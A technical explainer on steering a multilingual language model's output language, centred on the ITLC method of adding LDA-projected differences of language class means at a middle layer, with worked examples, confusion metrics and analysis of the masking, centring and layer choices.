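# Steering a language model's output language with LDA-projected class means at one layer

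## How language models represent language and how steering changes it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. It can make a model answer an English question in French, or keep it answering in Korean when it would otherwise switch to English. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Lopo, Habibi et al., 2025) proposes one such method, Inference-Time Language Control (ITLC). ITLC adds a single vector at one middle layer. It derives that vector from the model's average activations for each language, using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a technique for finding directions that separate labelled groups. Other methods add plain averages at every layer, or act only near the end of the network or on a few of its components. Researchers disagree about which direction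 to add, how strongly, and at how many layers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary shared by all its languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vocabulary of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, has 151,936 tokens, including 94,666 in the Latin script and 27,658 that contain Chinese or Japanese characters. The model writes one token at a time, and every token in the vocabulary is a candidate each time, so the output can switch languages at any token.

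Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that changes from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model on which Lopo and colleagues built ITLC, that vector has 896 entries. Each layer has an attention block, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to what was there before:

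h(next layer) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers read from it and add to it. They can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, but they do not overwrite it.

To choose the next token, the model compares the final hidden state h with a vector e that it stores for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product h · e is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. The logit depends on the length of e as well as its direction, and Zhang and colleagues found that tokens from the languages with the most training text have longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from lower-resource scripts. A Thai token therefore tends to need a closer match in direction to reach the same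 logit.

### Steering by addition

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how adding αv affects the output. The added αv travels along the residual stream to the output. Later layers also compute different results because their input has changed, and these differences add a remainder to αv. A normalisation step then rescales the total before the final comparison with the token vectors.

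The simplest way to compute v is to take the difference in means (DiffMean). This involves running texts that show some property and texts that do not through the model, averaging each group's hidden states at one layer, and subtracting the second average from the first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this for traits such as joy, with 500 model-written texts in each group. For the group to subtract, they tried both texts showing the opposite trait and texts that the model produced from an empty prompt.

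Difference-in-means vectors do not always work. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour, comparing the logit gap between the two answers with and without steering. The gap moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Steering worked best when the two groups of hidden states used to compute the vector overlapped little after projection onto the line between their means. Language looks like a favourable case, since a linear classifier tested by Lopo and colleagues identified the language of middle-layer states with an F1 score of about 92 out of 100. However, a classifier may rely on directions other than the line between the means.

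### A language is a class, not a quantity

A response can be more or less joyful, so it makes sense to add more or less of a joy vector. Languages offer no such scale. French and English are two members of a set of K classes, and a model that leaves English may land in any of the other K − 1. A language shift therefore needs a source as well as a target. If μ(x) is the class mean of language x, the average hidden state over many texts in that language at one layer, the vector is

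v = μ(target) − μ(source)

The subtraction is based on the idea that a hidden state might split into a part for the meaning and a part for the language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, express this as a pair of equations in which the state for "the capital of Canada" would be Ottawa plus English, and the state for the Dutch phrase would be Ottawa plus Dutch. If so, subtracting the English part and adding the Dutch part changes the language but not the meaning. They tested this by mixing the hidden states of the two versions in varying proportions and letting the model continue. For most models, accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. All four models they studied leaned towards English, so the halfway point between two language means is not neutral.

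Steering methods differ in what they subtract from the target language's mean. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering in 32 languages, subtracts the mean of one source language, so its 32 class means give a vector for each of 992 ordered pairs. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) also works with pairs, averaging over matching question-and-answer texts in English and the target language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) subtracts the combined mean of all other languages, which gives one vector per target regardless of the source. If states do split into meaning plus language, adding that vector to an English state removes a blend of many languages and leaves some of the English part behind. ITLC works with pairs, and its shift vector δ is the target language's vector minus the source's, after LDA has reduced both.

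Schut and colleagues also give a simple example of language steering, though they mainly asked whether models pick topic words in English before translating them. To get a sentence on a given topic in a given language, they combined a topic vector with a language vector such as h(Dutch) − h(English), each computed as a difference between sets of sentences. Their data covered 72 words in five languages, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in each language. They counted a run as a success if the target word appeared and the text did not start stuttering. On 50 held-out prompts, the best strength was 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector.

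That 10 means little outside their set-up, because α multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and how the vector is built. For the same reason, it can't be compared with the α = 1 that Lopo and colleagues used for cross-lingual control in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and neither value can be compared with those in *CLaS-Bench*, which divides its vectors by their length before multiplying.

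### Why the chosen word flips

A small invented example shows how a gradual push produces an abrupt change. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, one for meaning and one for language, with English negative and French positive. The English word "lake" has the vector (1, −1) and the French word "lac" has (1, 1). The model is about to write English, with h = (3.5, −1.5), and the steering vector is v = (0, 1). The dot products give:

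- logit of "lake" = 5 − α
- logit of "lac" = 2 + α
- gap ("lac" minus "lake") = −3 + 2α

| α | "lake" | "lac" | Gap | Probability of "lac" | Higher-scoring word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 5% | lake |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 27% | lake |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 73% | lac |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | +3 | 95% | lac |

The gap grows by two for every unit of α, but a model that always picks the highest logit switches from "lake" to "lac" at α = 1.5. Below that value, steering changes both logits but not the output. A model that samples from the probabilities instead writes "lac" more often as α increases, following an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 1.5.

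Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the same S-shape holds for a whole group of tokens sharing a concept, in a simplified model where the logits are W(h + αv), which is linear in α. In full-size transformers, normalisation and the later layers make the logits nonlinear in α. The curves measured there were still mostly S-shaped, but the measurements covered traits such as joy, not languages.

A real vocabulary also contains words for "lake" in other languages, such as "lago" and "meer", and "lac" has to score higher than those too. A vector that only pointed away from English could raise the scores of all three, so the steering vector has to include the target language's mean as well as the source's.

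How close a model is to switching languages depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B at the points where it slipped into the wrong script during translation. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Steering only has to reorder a few top candidates to fix such a slip. Switching a model from consistent English output to Thai probably takes stronger steering.

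A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so writing one French word makes the next more likely to be French. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tested this effect in Llama3-8B, which often switches to English. In each faulty response they found the confusion point, the first token in an unwanted language, and replaced it with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model produced for the same prompt. The share of responses entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9% on average over 15 languages. The gain was larger for Russian (28.0% to 78.6%) than for Turkish (33.0% to 50.0%).

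One token was enough to fix many responses, though nearly a third still failed, compared with about 3% for the tuned model. *TLPO* (2026), a training method, relies on the same fact and concentrates its weight updates on the most likely tokens at the confusion point. This suggests that steering may matter most over the first few tokens of an answer.

### Language confusion and its measures

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for when a model answers in a language other than the one the user wants. It can affect a full response, single lines or single words. They distinguished it from code-switching, the natural mixing of languages, as when a Japanese writer uses the abbreviation "AI".

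Their benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting the user writes in the language wanted for the answer (2,600 prompts). In the cross-lingual setting an English prompt asks for an answer in another language (4,500 prompts). Checking relies on language identification (LID), the automatic recognition of a text's language, for which they used the fastText classifier. Three scores follow:

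- The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language.
- The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of responses without a stray word, counted only among those that passed the line test.
- The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR).

If four of ten answers that should be in Arabic contain a line of English, LPR is 6/10, or 60%. If one of the other six has an English word inside an Arabic line, WPR is 5/6, or 83%. LCPR, the harmonic mean of the two, is then about 70%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, which matters when the two scores are far apart. Marchisio and colleagues describe a model that answers in Arabic one time in a hundred and in English otherwise. Its LPR is 1%, its WPR is a misleading 100%, and its LCPR is 2%.

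The word test misses English words in Latin-script languages such as French, because for those languages it checks only for characters from outside the Latin script. It checks for English dictionary words only in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese.

In the original 2024 results, Llama 3 70B had an average monolingual LPR of 46.0%. Its successor, Llama 3.1, averaged 99.0% in the monolingual setting but reached only 81.4% in the cross-lingual setting. Confusion was rarer but still present by October 2025, when Zhang and colleagues published rates for commercial models on a translation test. Stray Latin-script characters appeared in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. LPR remains in use, and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) treats it as arguably more fundamental than task performance, because an answer in the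 wrong language may be useless to the user.

Steering has to be judged on relevance as well as language, because a model steered toward French could reach an LPR of 100% by answering every question with the same French sentence. *CLaS-Bench* therefore measures both. Its language measure is the share of outputs that fastText identifies as the target language. For relevance, another language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits the question. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

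### FLORES-200

Several methods, including ITLC, compute their class means from FLORES-200, which *No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced to test machine translation. It contains 3,001 sentences from English-language Wikimedia projects, professionally translated into 204 languages. *GlotLID* (2023) lists 997 sentences for development, 1,012 for development testing and 992 in an unreleased test set. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which describes the smaller, earlier edition, reports that the sentences average about 20 words and come from news, children's books and travel guides.

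The collection is useful for steering because it is parallel, meaning that every language has the same sentences. If a sentence's hidden state is the sum of a meaning part and a language part, the average meaning part is identical for French and English, so subtracting one mean from the other cancels it. With unmatched texts, any difference in topic between the French and English samples stays in the resulting vector. *CLaS-Bench* computes its means from 10 million tokens of unmatched text per language, which evens out chance differences in topic but not systematic ones.

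The translations vary in quality. In *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025), one native speaker per language re-checked the first 50 development sentences of FLORES+, the maintained version of the dataset, in four languages. The speakers judged 34 of the 50 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. Scattered errors should largely average out over a thousand sentences, but consistent ones will not. The Japanese translations use the polite register throughout, even though the originals are written prose, so a Japanese class mean computed from them presumably encodes politeness as well as language.

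## Building a language vector from LDA-projected class means

ITLC uses the FLORES-200 sentences to produce one vector of 896 numbers for each ordered pair of languages. Lopo and colleagues compress each hidden state to 100 numbers, average these by language, set some of the averages to zero and map the result back to 896 dimensions. Without the zeroing, this is equivalent to taking the plain difference in means and removing the part outside a chosen 100-dimensional subspace.

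### One state per sentence

Lopo and colleagues run each sentence through Qwen2.5-0.5B and read off the hidden states at a middle layer. A sentence of T tokens has T such states, H₁ to H_T, and mean pooling turns them into one:

h = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

The stated aim is to count only meaningful tokens, which presumably means leaving out padding, the filler added to make sentences in a batch the same length.

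Lopo and colleagues trained on the development sentences of FLORES-200 and tested on the development-test sentences. SEACrowd, a research collective that includes several of the authors, released the code. The usage example in its README, *Inference-Time Language Control (ITLC)*, loads a single "validation" split and sets aside a random fifth of the states for testing. If that split holds the 997 development sentences, there are 204 × 997 = 203,388 states, about 163,000 of them for training.

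A random split makes the training sets slightly less parallel, because the same sentence can be in the training set in French and the test set in English. Any two languages then share about four fifths of their training sentences. Each mean is computed from roughly 800 sentences, so this mismatch should have little effect.

The 204 classes listed in the README are combinations of language and script. Simplified and traditional Chinese are separate classes, as are Acehnese in Arabic script and in Latin script. Arabic in its own script accounts for nine classes, eight of them regional varieties. LDA therefore learns to separate scripts and dialects as well as languages.

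### Directions that separate the languages

A class mean records where a language's states are centred, but not how widely they scatter around that centre. LDA takes both into account by comparing two matrices, each 896 × 896 here. The within-class scatter S_W measures how far states lie from the mean μ(c) of their own language c. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the language means lie from the overall mean m, with N(c) the number of states in language c:

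S_W = sum over all states h of (h − μ(c))(h − μ(c))ᵀ

S_B = sum over all languages c of N(c) (μ(c) − m)(μ(c) − m)ᵀ

For a direction w, the number wᵀS_B w is the spread of the language means along w, and wᵀS_W w is the spread of states within their languages. LDA looks for the directions with the largest ratio of the two:

J(w) = wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w

A direction can score well because the languages lie far apart along it, or because states of the same language vary little along it. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives S_B w = λS_W w, where λ is the ratio J(w). LDA takes solutions in decreasing order of λ and makes them the columns of a matrix W.

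At most K − 1 columns are useful, because the K deviations μ(c) − m sum to zero when weighted by N(c), so at most K − 1 of them are independent. Any further solution has λ = 0, so the language means coincide along it. With 204 classes, the limit is 203 columns, less than a quarter of the model's 896 dimensions. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a guide to the LDA code in the Python library scikit-learn, describes this as "in general a rather strong dimensionality reduction".

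A small invented example shows how LDA departs from the difference in means. Suppose that there are two languages and that a hidden state has two entries. The difference in means is Δ = (2, 1). The within-class covariance Σ, which is S_W divided by the number of states, is diag(4, 1). States of one language therefore vary four times as much in the first entry as in the second, measured by variance. With two classes J(w) is proportional to (w · Δ)² / wᵀΣw, which gives:

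| Direction w | (w · Δ)² | wᵀΣw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), first entry only | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 1), second entry only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1), difference in means | 25 | 17 | 1.47 |
| (0.5, 1), LDA | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The difference in means points mostly along the first entry, where the gap between the languages is larger but the states are also noisier. LDA tilts towards the quieter second entry. *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, which steers models towards sound reasoning, derives the general two-class solution. The numerator's derivative is a multiple of Δ and the denominator's is a multiple of Σw, so at the maximum Σw must itself be a multiple of Δ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the direction that *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses for steering:

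w = Σ⁻¹Δ

In the example this is (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), the last row of the table.

ITLC measures the scatter on sentence averages but adds its vector to the states of single tokens. Much of the variation from token to token averages out within a sentence, so LDA hardly penalises directions along which sentence averages vary little, even if the token states being steered vary a lot along them.

### Keeping 100 of the 203 directions

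Lopo and colleagues keep only the first k columns of W, so that each state becomes k numbers:

z = Wᵀh

To choose k, they tried 20, 40, 50, 100, 150 and 203. For each value, they trained a single-layer linear classifier to identify the language from z, using ten passes over the training data. Accuracy peaked at about 90.63% with k = 100, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing among 204 classes. This peak is close to the F1 score of their linear classifier on the full middle-layer states. Although accuracy and F1 are different measures, the 100 LDA coordinates seem to keep nearly everything about language that a linear classifier can use.

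The accuracy test is weaker evidence about how many directions language occupies. Accuracy falls above k = 100, probably because of the training. The larger classifier has twice as many weights to fit in the same ten passes, and the late directions, which have the lowest ratios, add more noise relative to signal. Lopo and colleagues attribute the fall to a major loss of language-specific information, but the first 100 directions are still present at k = 203, and a classifier could ignore the other 103 by giving them zero weight. The test also involved no steering, so it shows only that k = 100 is the best setting for recognising languages, which may not be the best for producing them.

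Discarding 103 directions may affect some language pairs more than others. LDA ranks directions by how well they separate the 204 classes overall, which favours directions that distinguish many classes. A difference between two Arabic dialects contributes little to this overall separation and could lie largely in the discarded directions. If so, the projection would remove more of the steering vector between two closely related languages than of the vector from English to Japanese.

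### Language vectors and the mask

The trained classifier has a weight matrix U with 204 rows and 100 columns. Its entry u_lj is the amount by which one unit of coordinate j raises the score of language l. Lopo and colleagues treat dimension j as active for language l only if

|u_lj| > 0.01

The language vector v_l then holds the average coordinate in each active dimension and zero elsewhere:

- v_l[j] = average of z[j] over the states of language l, if j is active for l
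- v_l[j] = 0, otherwise

Projection by Wᵀ is linear, so averaging the projected states gives the same result as projecting the average state. Without the mask, v_l is therefore the class mean in LDA coordinates, Wᵀμ(l).

### Returning to 896 dimensions

A vector of 100 numbers does not fit into a residual stream of 896. Many 896-dimensional vectors have the same 100 LDA coordinates, so Wᵀ has no ordinary inverse, and ITLC uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. This maps a list of coordinates to the shortest vector that has them. If the columns of W are independent, the formula is

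v_l(full) = W(WᵀW)⁻¹ v_l

For source language x and target language y, the shift vector is

δ = v_y(full) − v_x(full)

ITLC adds αδ to the hidden state at the middle layer.

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| h | 896 | Hidden state, averaged over a sentence when fitting |
| W | 896 × 100 | LDA directions, one per column |
| z | 100 | LDA coordinates of a state |
| U | 204 × 100 | Weights of the language classifier |
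| v_l | 100 | Masked class mean of language l |
| δ | 896 | Shift vector from one language to another |

A single LDA fit covers all 204 languages, which gives 204 × 203 = 41,412 ordered source-target pairs. SEACrowd distributes the fitted LDA model and the language vectors for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The user picks the source and target languages by number, such as 48 for English and 80 for Japanese, and can also choose the injection layer.

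The injection can cover different stretches of text. Number the tokens from 1, with the prompt ending at position T_input. Lopo and colleagues define three modes:

- Prompt-only adds αδ at positions 1 to T_input.
- Generated-only adds αδ from position T_input + 1 onwards.
- Prompt-and-generated adds αδ at every position.

Prompt-only steering can still influence the answer after the prompt has ended, because the attention blocks in later layers keep using the altered prompt states. Generated-only steering, as the formula is written, does not steer the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the state at the last prompt position, which the formula leaves unchanged. Nie and colleagues repaired many confused responses by replacing one token, so this omission could matter when the model is likely to start in the wrong language.

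If the source and target languages are the same, as when a user writes in Korean and wants a Korean answer, δ would be zero, so Lopo and colleagues add only the target's vector v_y(full).

### The shift as a projection of the difference in means

Leaving out the mask, the whole construction reduces to one line. The difference between the two language vectors is Wᵀμ(y) − Wᵀμ(x) = WᵀΔ, where Δ = μ(y) − μ(x) is the DiffMean vector. Mapping it back gives

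δ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀΔ = PΔ

The matrix P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the LDA directions span. ITLC adds the part of Δ inside that space and drops the part orthogonal to it. At the injected layer, this leaves unchanged any part of the hidden state that is orthogonal to all 100 directions. Later layers compute with the altered state and can change any part of it.

ITLC and DiffMean change a state's LDA coordinates by the same amount, because Wᵀδ = WᵀPΔ = WᵀΔ. In these coordinates, a strength of α = 1 moves the average source state exactly onto the average target state. ITLC's vector is the shortest one that does this.

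The same algebra explains an observation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Adding difference-in-means (DiffMean) vectors for other behaviours to one class of states made those states overlap with the other class along the LDA direction. A DiffMean vector already covers the distance between the class means along that direction, and it also moves the states in other directions.

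The two methods therefore differ only in the part that ITLC drops, (I − P)Δ, where I is the identity matrix. The algebra alone doesn't show whether dropping it helps. ITLC steers with less disturbance if the dropped part reflects quirks of the sample, but loses useful information if later layers use that part to decide the output language.

In the two-class example, the only LDA direction is w = (0.5, 1). Projecting Δ = (2, 1) onto it takes one step:

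δ = (w · Δ / w · w) w = (2 / 1.25) × (0.5, 1) = (0.8, 1.6)

The cosine between δ and Δ is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The projection shortens the vector by the same factor, from 2.24 to 1.79, as any orthogonal projection does. ITLC and DiffMean therefore differ in strength at the same α, even in the same model and layer, with DiffMean adding the longer vector.

With two classes ITLC therefore points exactly along the ordinary LDA direction Σ⁻¹Δ. A third language changes this completely. Suppose its mean does not lie on the line through the first two. There are now two LDA directions, and together they span the whole plane. The projection onto a plane of a vector already in it returns the vector unchanged:

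δ = (2, 1)

The noise in the first entry no longer has any effect. The covariance Σ affects ITLC only by determining the space to project onto, so Σ has no effect when that space contains Δ. Adding a language to the fit can therefore change the vector between two others even if their data stay the same.

Qwen2.5-0.5B lies between these cases. Its 203 possible directions cannot span all 896 dimensions. They span the differences between language means after multiplication by Σ⁻¹, so part of Δ generally lies outside their span. Keeping only 100 directions reduces the space to about 11% of the dimensions. A random vector projected onto that space would keep about a third of its length, since √(100/896) ≈ 0.33. The difference between two language means should keep more, because LDA selects directions that separate the language means.

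The pseudo-inverse has a large influence on the outcome. Multiplying the 100 coordinates by W itself would also produce a vector of the right size. scikit-learn's *discriminant_analysis.py*, the library's LDA code, scales W so that states of one language have variance 1 in every LDA coordinate, or WᵀΣW = I. With that scaling and all K − 1 directions kept, multiplying by W gives WWᵀΔ = Σ⁻¹Δ, whatever the number of classes:

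| Method | Two languages | Three languages |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Back to full size by pseudo-inverse, as in ITLC | (0.8, 1.6) | (2, 1) |
| Back to full size by W | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Multiplying by W always gives more weight to directions with low within-class variance. The pseudo-inverse removes this extra weight as far as the LDA space allows, and removes it completely in the three-language case.

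Other work on language steering also uses LDA, but with a different vector. *LangFIR* (2026) steers with sparse features of the hidden state, and its LDA baseline is a direction that best separates the target language from non-target languages. *CLaS-Bench* also includes LDA among its methods for finding a steering direction. A single discriminant direction resembles the two-class case above, where LDA has its full effect. ITLC instead projects a difference in means onto many directions, so a poor result for one discriminant direction does not necessarily apply to ITLC.

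### What the mask can do

The mask breaks the link with the difference in means because it applies to each language separately. For coordinate j, write a_x and a_y for the source and target averages. The shift along j depends on which languages have j active:

- If j is active for both, the shift is a_y − a_x.
- If j is active for the source only, it is −a_x.
- If j is active for the target only, it is a_y.
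- If j is active for neither, it is 0.

When dimension j is active for only one language, whatever the two means share in that dimension doesn't cancel and stays in the vector. Suppose the LDA coordinates of the source mean are (5, 1) and those of the target mean are (5, 3). The shift should be (0, 2). But if the first dimension is active only for the source and the second is active for both, the masked vectors are (5, 1) and (0, 3), and their difference is (−5, 2).

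This vector is 2.7 times as long as the correct one, and most of its length lies along a coordinate where the two languages do not differ. It stays within the LDA space because the mapping back to 896 dimensions cannot leave that space. But it would shift every steered state by −5 along that coordinate, away from a value both languages share.

How often this happens depends on how many dimensions the threshold removes, which is not given in the paper or the README. It can be estimated roughly from the initial weights of such classifiers. PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks, by default draws the initial weights of a linear layer with 100 inputs evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. Before training, about a tenth of them would be below the threshold of 0.01 in magnitude, and roughly 18 of the 100 dimensions would be active for exactly one language of a given pair. Training should spread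 the weights out and leave fewer below the threshold. By this estimate, the mask removes a small minority of dimensions, though one large shared offset is enough to distort a shift.

The size of a single weight is also an imperfect sign of whether a dimension matters. Adding the same number to every entry in column j of U shifts all 204 scores equally and leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between languages' weights matter. If u_xj = 0.5 and u_yj = 0.005, coordinate j helps to tell x from y, yet the mask removes it for y.

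The mask should be harmless if the states are centred, meaning that the overall mean m is subtracted before the projection. LDA can itself act as a classifier, and in scikit-learn's coordinates its weight for language l in dimension j equals the centred class mean of l in that dimension. A weight below 0.01 would then mean a class mean below 0.01, in units where states of one language have a standard deviation of 1, and setting it to zero would change almost nothing. Lopo and colleagues trained their classifier separately, so its weights may differ from LDA's, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern.

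If the overall mean of all languages is (4.5, 2) in LDA coordinates, centring changes the two class means in the numerical example to (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1). Masking the first dimension for the target then gives a language vector of (−0.5, 2) instead of (−5, 2). The error in the first dimension shrinks from 5 to 0.5, which is the distance along that dimension between the two languages and the average language.

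### Centring and rescaling

Neither the paper nor the README states whether ITLC centres the states. The formula z = Wᵀh contains no subtraction. The implementation, however, probably uses scikit-learn. The "SVD solver" that Lopo and colleagues mention is the default in scikit-learn's LDA, and the README's example splits the data with a function from the same library. With that solver, scikit-learn's projection subtracts the overall mean first:

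z = Wᵀ(h − m)

If ITLC uses this function to compute its language vectors, the vectors are centred and the mask probably does little harm. Without the mask, centring would make no difference for pairs of different languages, because m cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

Centring also affects what ITLC adds when the source and target languages are the same. With centring, v_y(full) is the projected difference between the target's mean and the mean of all languages, which is similar to the single vector that *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses for each target. Without centring, ITLC would add the target's projected class mean, including what all languages have in common.

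It is harder to tell how the hidden states were rescaled. Lopo and colleagues write that they apply LDA to "scaled hidden states" but describe neither the scaling nor any step that reverses it. They may mean the scaling that scikit-learn's solver does internally. The solver divides each entry of the hidden state by its within-class standard deviation and then builds the same division into W, so the finished W applies to unscaled hidden states and nothing needs reversing.

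They may instead have rescaled the states before passing them to LDA. The pseudo-inverse would then return a vector in rescaled units, and adding it to ordinary hidden states would distort the vector. In the two-class example, the standard deviations are 2 and 1. Dividing by them turns Δ = (2, 1) into (1, 1) and makes the covariance the identity matrix. LDA then picks the direction (1, 1), and the projection returns (1, 1).

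Adding that vector directly would shift the first entry half as far as DiffMean does. Multiplying it by the standard deviations first would give (2, 1), exactly the DiffMean vector. The same data and languages can therefore give (0.8, 1.6), (1, 1) or (2, 1), depending on a preprocessing step that the paper mentions in one word. The accuracy of 90.63% doesn't show which case applies, because LDA compensates for rescaled inputs and produces the same coordinates z either way.

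Someone rebuilding ITLC can check for both problems with one calculation. After adding δ with α = 1, the average source state should have the same LDA coordinates as the average target state. In the example, the two averages differ by 2 along w = (0.5, 1). Adding (0.8, 1.6) closes the whole gap, while adding an unreversed (1, 1) closes only 1.5 of it. A mask that leaves a shared offset in place would also cause a mismatch, in the dimensions that are active for only one of the two languages.

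## The case for intervening at one middle layer

δ could be computed at any layer, since every layer has hidden states to average. Lopo and colleagues chose the middle of Qwen2.5-0.5B because they found that the hidden states of a sentence and its translations are most alike there, yet a simple classifier can still tell the languages apart. They infer that a middle-layer state mostly represents meaning shared across languages, with a separable part that represents the language. Replacing that part should change the language of the answer with little loss of meaning.

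### How close translations lie

Lopo and colleagues averaged the token states of each sentence and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the averages for the sentence's translations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The sentences came from seven parallel collections, including FLORES-200 and a Bible corpus covering 828 language pairs. They repeated the measurements on LaBSE, a sentence encoder of similar size trained to give translations similar vectors.

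The table shows the mean cosines, together with F1 scores for two ways of identifying the language of a FLORES-200 sentence from its averaged state.

| Model and layer | Cosine between translations | Linear probe (F1) | Nearest neighbours (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first | 0.591 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, middle | 0.922 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, last | 0.375 | 92.5 | 71.7 |
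| LaBSE, first | 0.634 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| LaBSE, middle | 0.758 | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| LaBSE, last | 0.754 | 70.9 | 3.9 |

If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. By this formula, turning a sentence's state into that of its translation means changing it by roughly 90% of its length in Qwen's first layer, 39% in the middle layer and 112% in the last. A smaller change should disturb less of what the state contains.

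A vector added at a middle layer only has to indicate the language, and the remaining layers can produce the words. Early states still depend heavily on the words of the input. Late states are close to the words of the output, so a vector added there has to supply the difference between "lake" and "lac" itself.

### Unrelated sentences are close too

A cosine of 0.922 means less if unrelated sentences score nearly as high. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, in 21 models from five families. Halfway through the network, randomly paired states had a mean cosine above 0.85 in every model. In four of the families, the mean rose quickly after the first layers, stayed high and dropped sharply in the last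 two layers, much like the cosines between translations in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Holmström and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5, but in its successor Qwen3 the figure reached 0.99 in some layers. Lopo and colleagues do not report a cosine for unrelated sentences. The size of this gap in the evidence is easy to work out with a correction from Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*. If s is the cosine of interest and μ is the mean cosine between unrelated questions at the same layer, the corrected similarity is

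(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

For s = 0.922 this gives 0.84 if μ is 0.5, 0.48 if μ is 0.85 and only 0.22 if μ is 0.9.

The representations of translations probably converge in the middle layers, though by less than the raw cosine similarities suggest. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared Finnish sentences with their English translations and with random English sentences. Cosine similarity followed the same pattern across layers for both kinds of pair, but it was clearly higher for translations. An untrained model also showed a gap, which cannot come from learned meaning and may come from shared names, numbers and punctuation.

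For this reason *MEXA* (2024), a method for measuring alignment with English, counts two sentences as aligned only if they are more similar than non-translations are. A related test is to pick out a sentence's translation from other sentences by similarity alone. Middle layers do best on that test in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models as well, although low-resource languages align poorly.

### Why the two language tests disagree

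In Qwen's middle layer, the linear probe scores 91.8 and the nearest-neighbour test scores 55.3 on the same states. The probe is a single linear layer that, for each language, learns a weight for each of the state's 896 entries. For the nearest-neighbour test, which involves no training, Lopo and colleagues stored 200 example states for each of 204 languages, found the 256 examples closest to each test state, and predicted its language by a vote among them.

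Each direction contributes to the distance between states in proportion to how much the states vary along it. A probe can ignore a direction that varies a lot and give a large weight to one that varies little. Suppose a state has two entries. The first represents topic and varies widely, and the second represents language, with French at 1 and English at −1. A French test sentence is at (3, 1), an English sentence on almost the same topic is at (3.5, −1), and a French sentence on another topic is at (8, 1). The squared distances from the test sentence are 4.25 to the English sentence and 25 to the French one, so its nearest neighbour is English. A linear probe that uses only the sign of the second entry identifies the language of all three sentences correctly.

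The vote is even harder if the 200 examples are the same sentences in every language. If only meaning determined distance, the 256 nearest examples would then be one sentence in all 204 languages and a second sentence in some of them, and the vote would be close to random. An F1 of 55 is far above chance, so language still has a considerable effect on distance in the middle layer.

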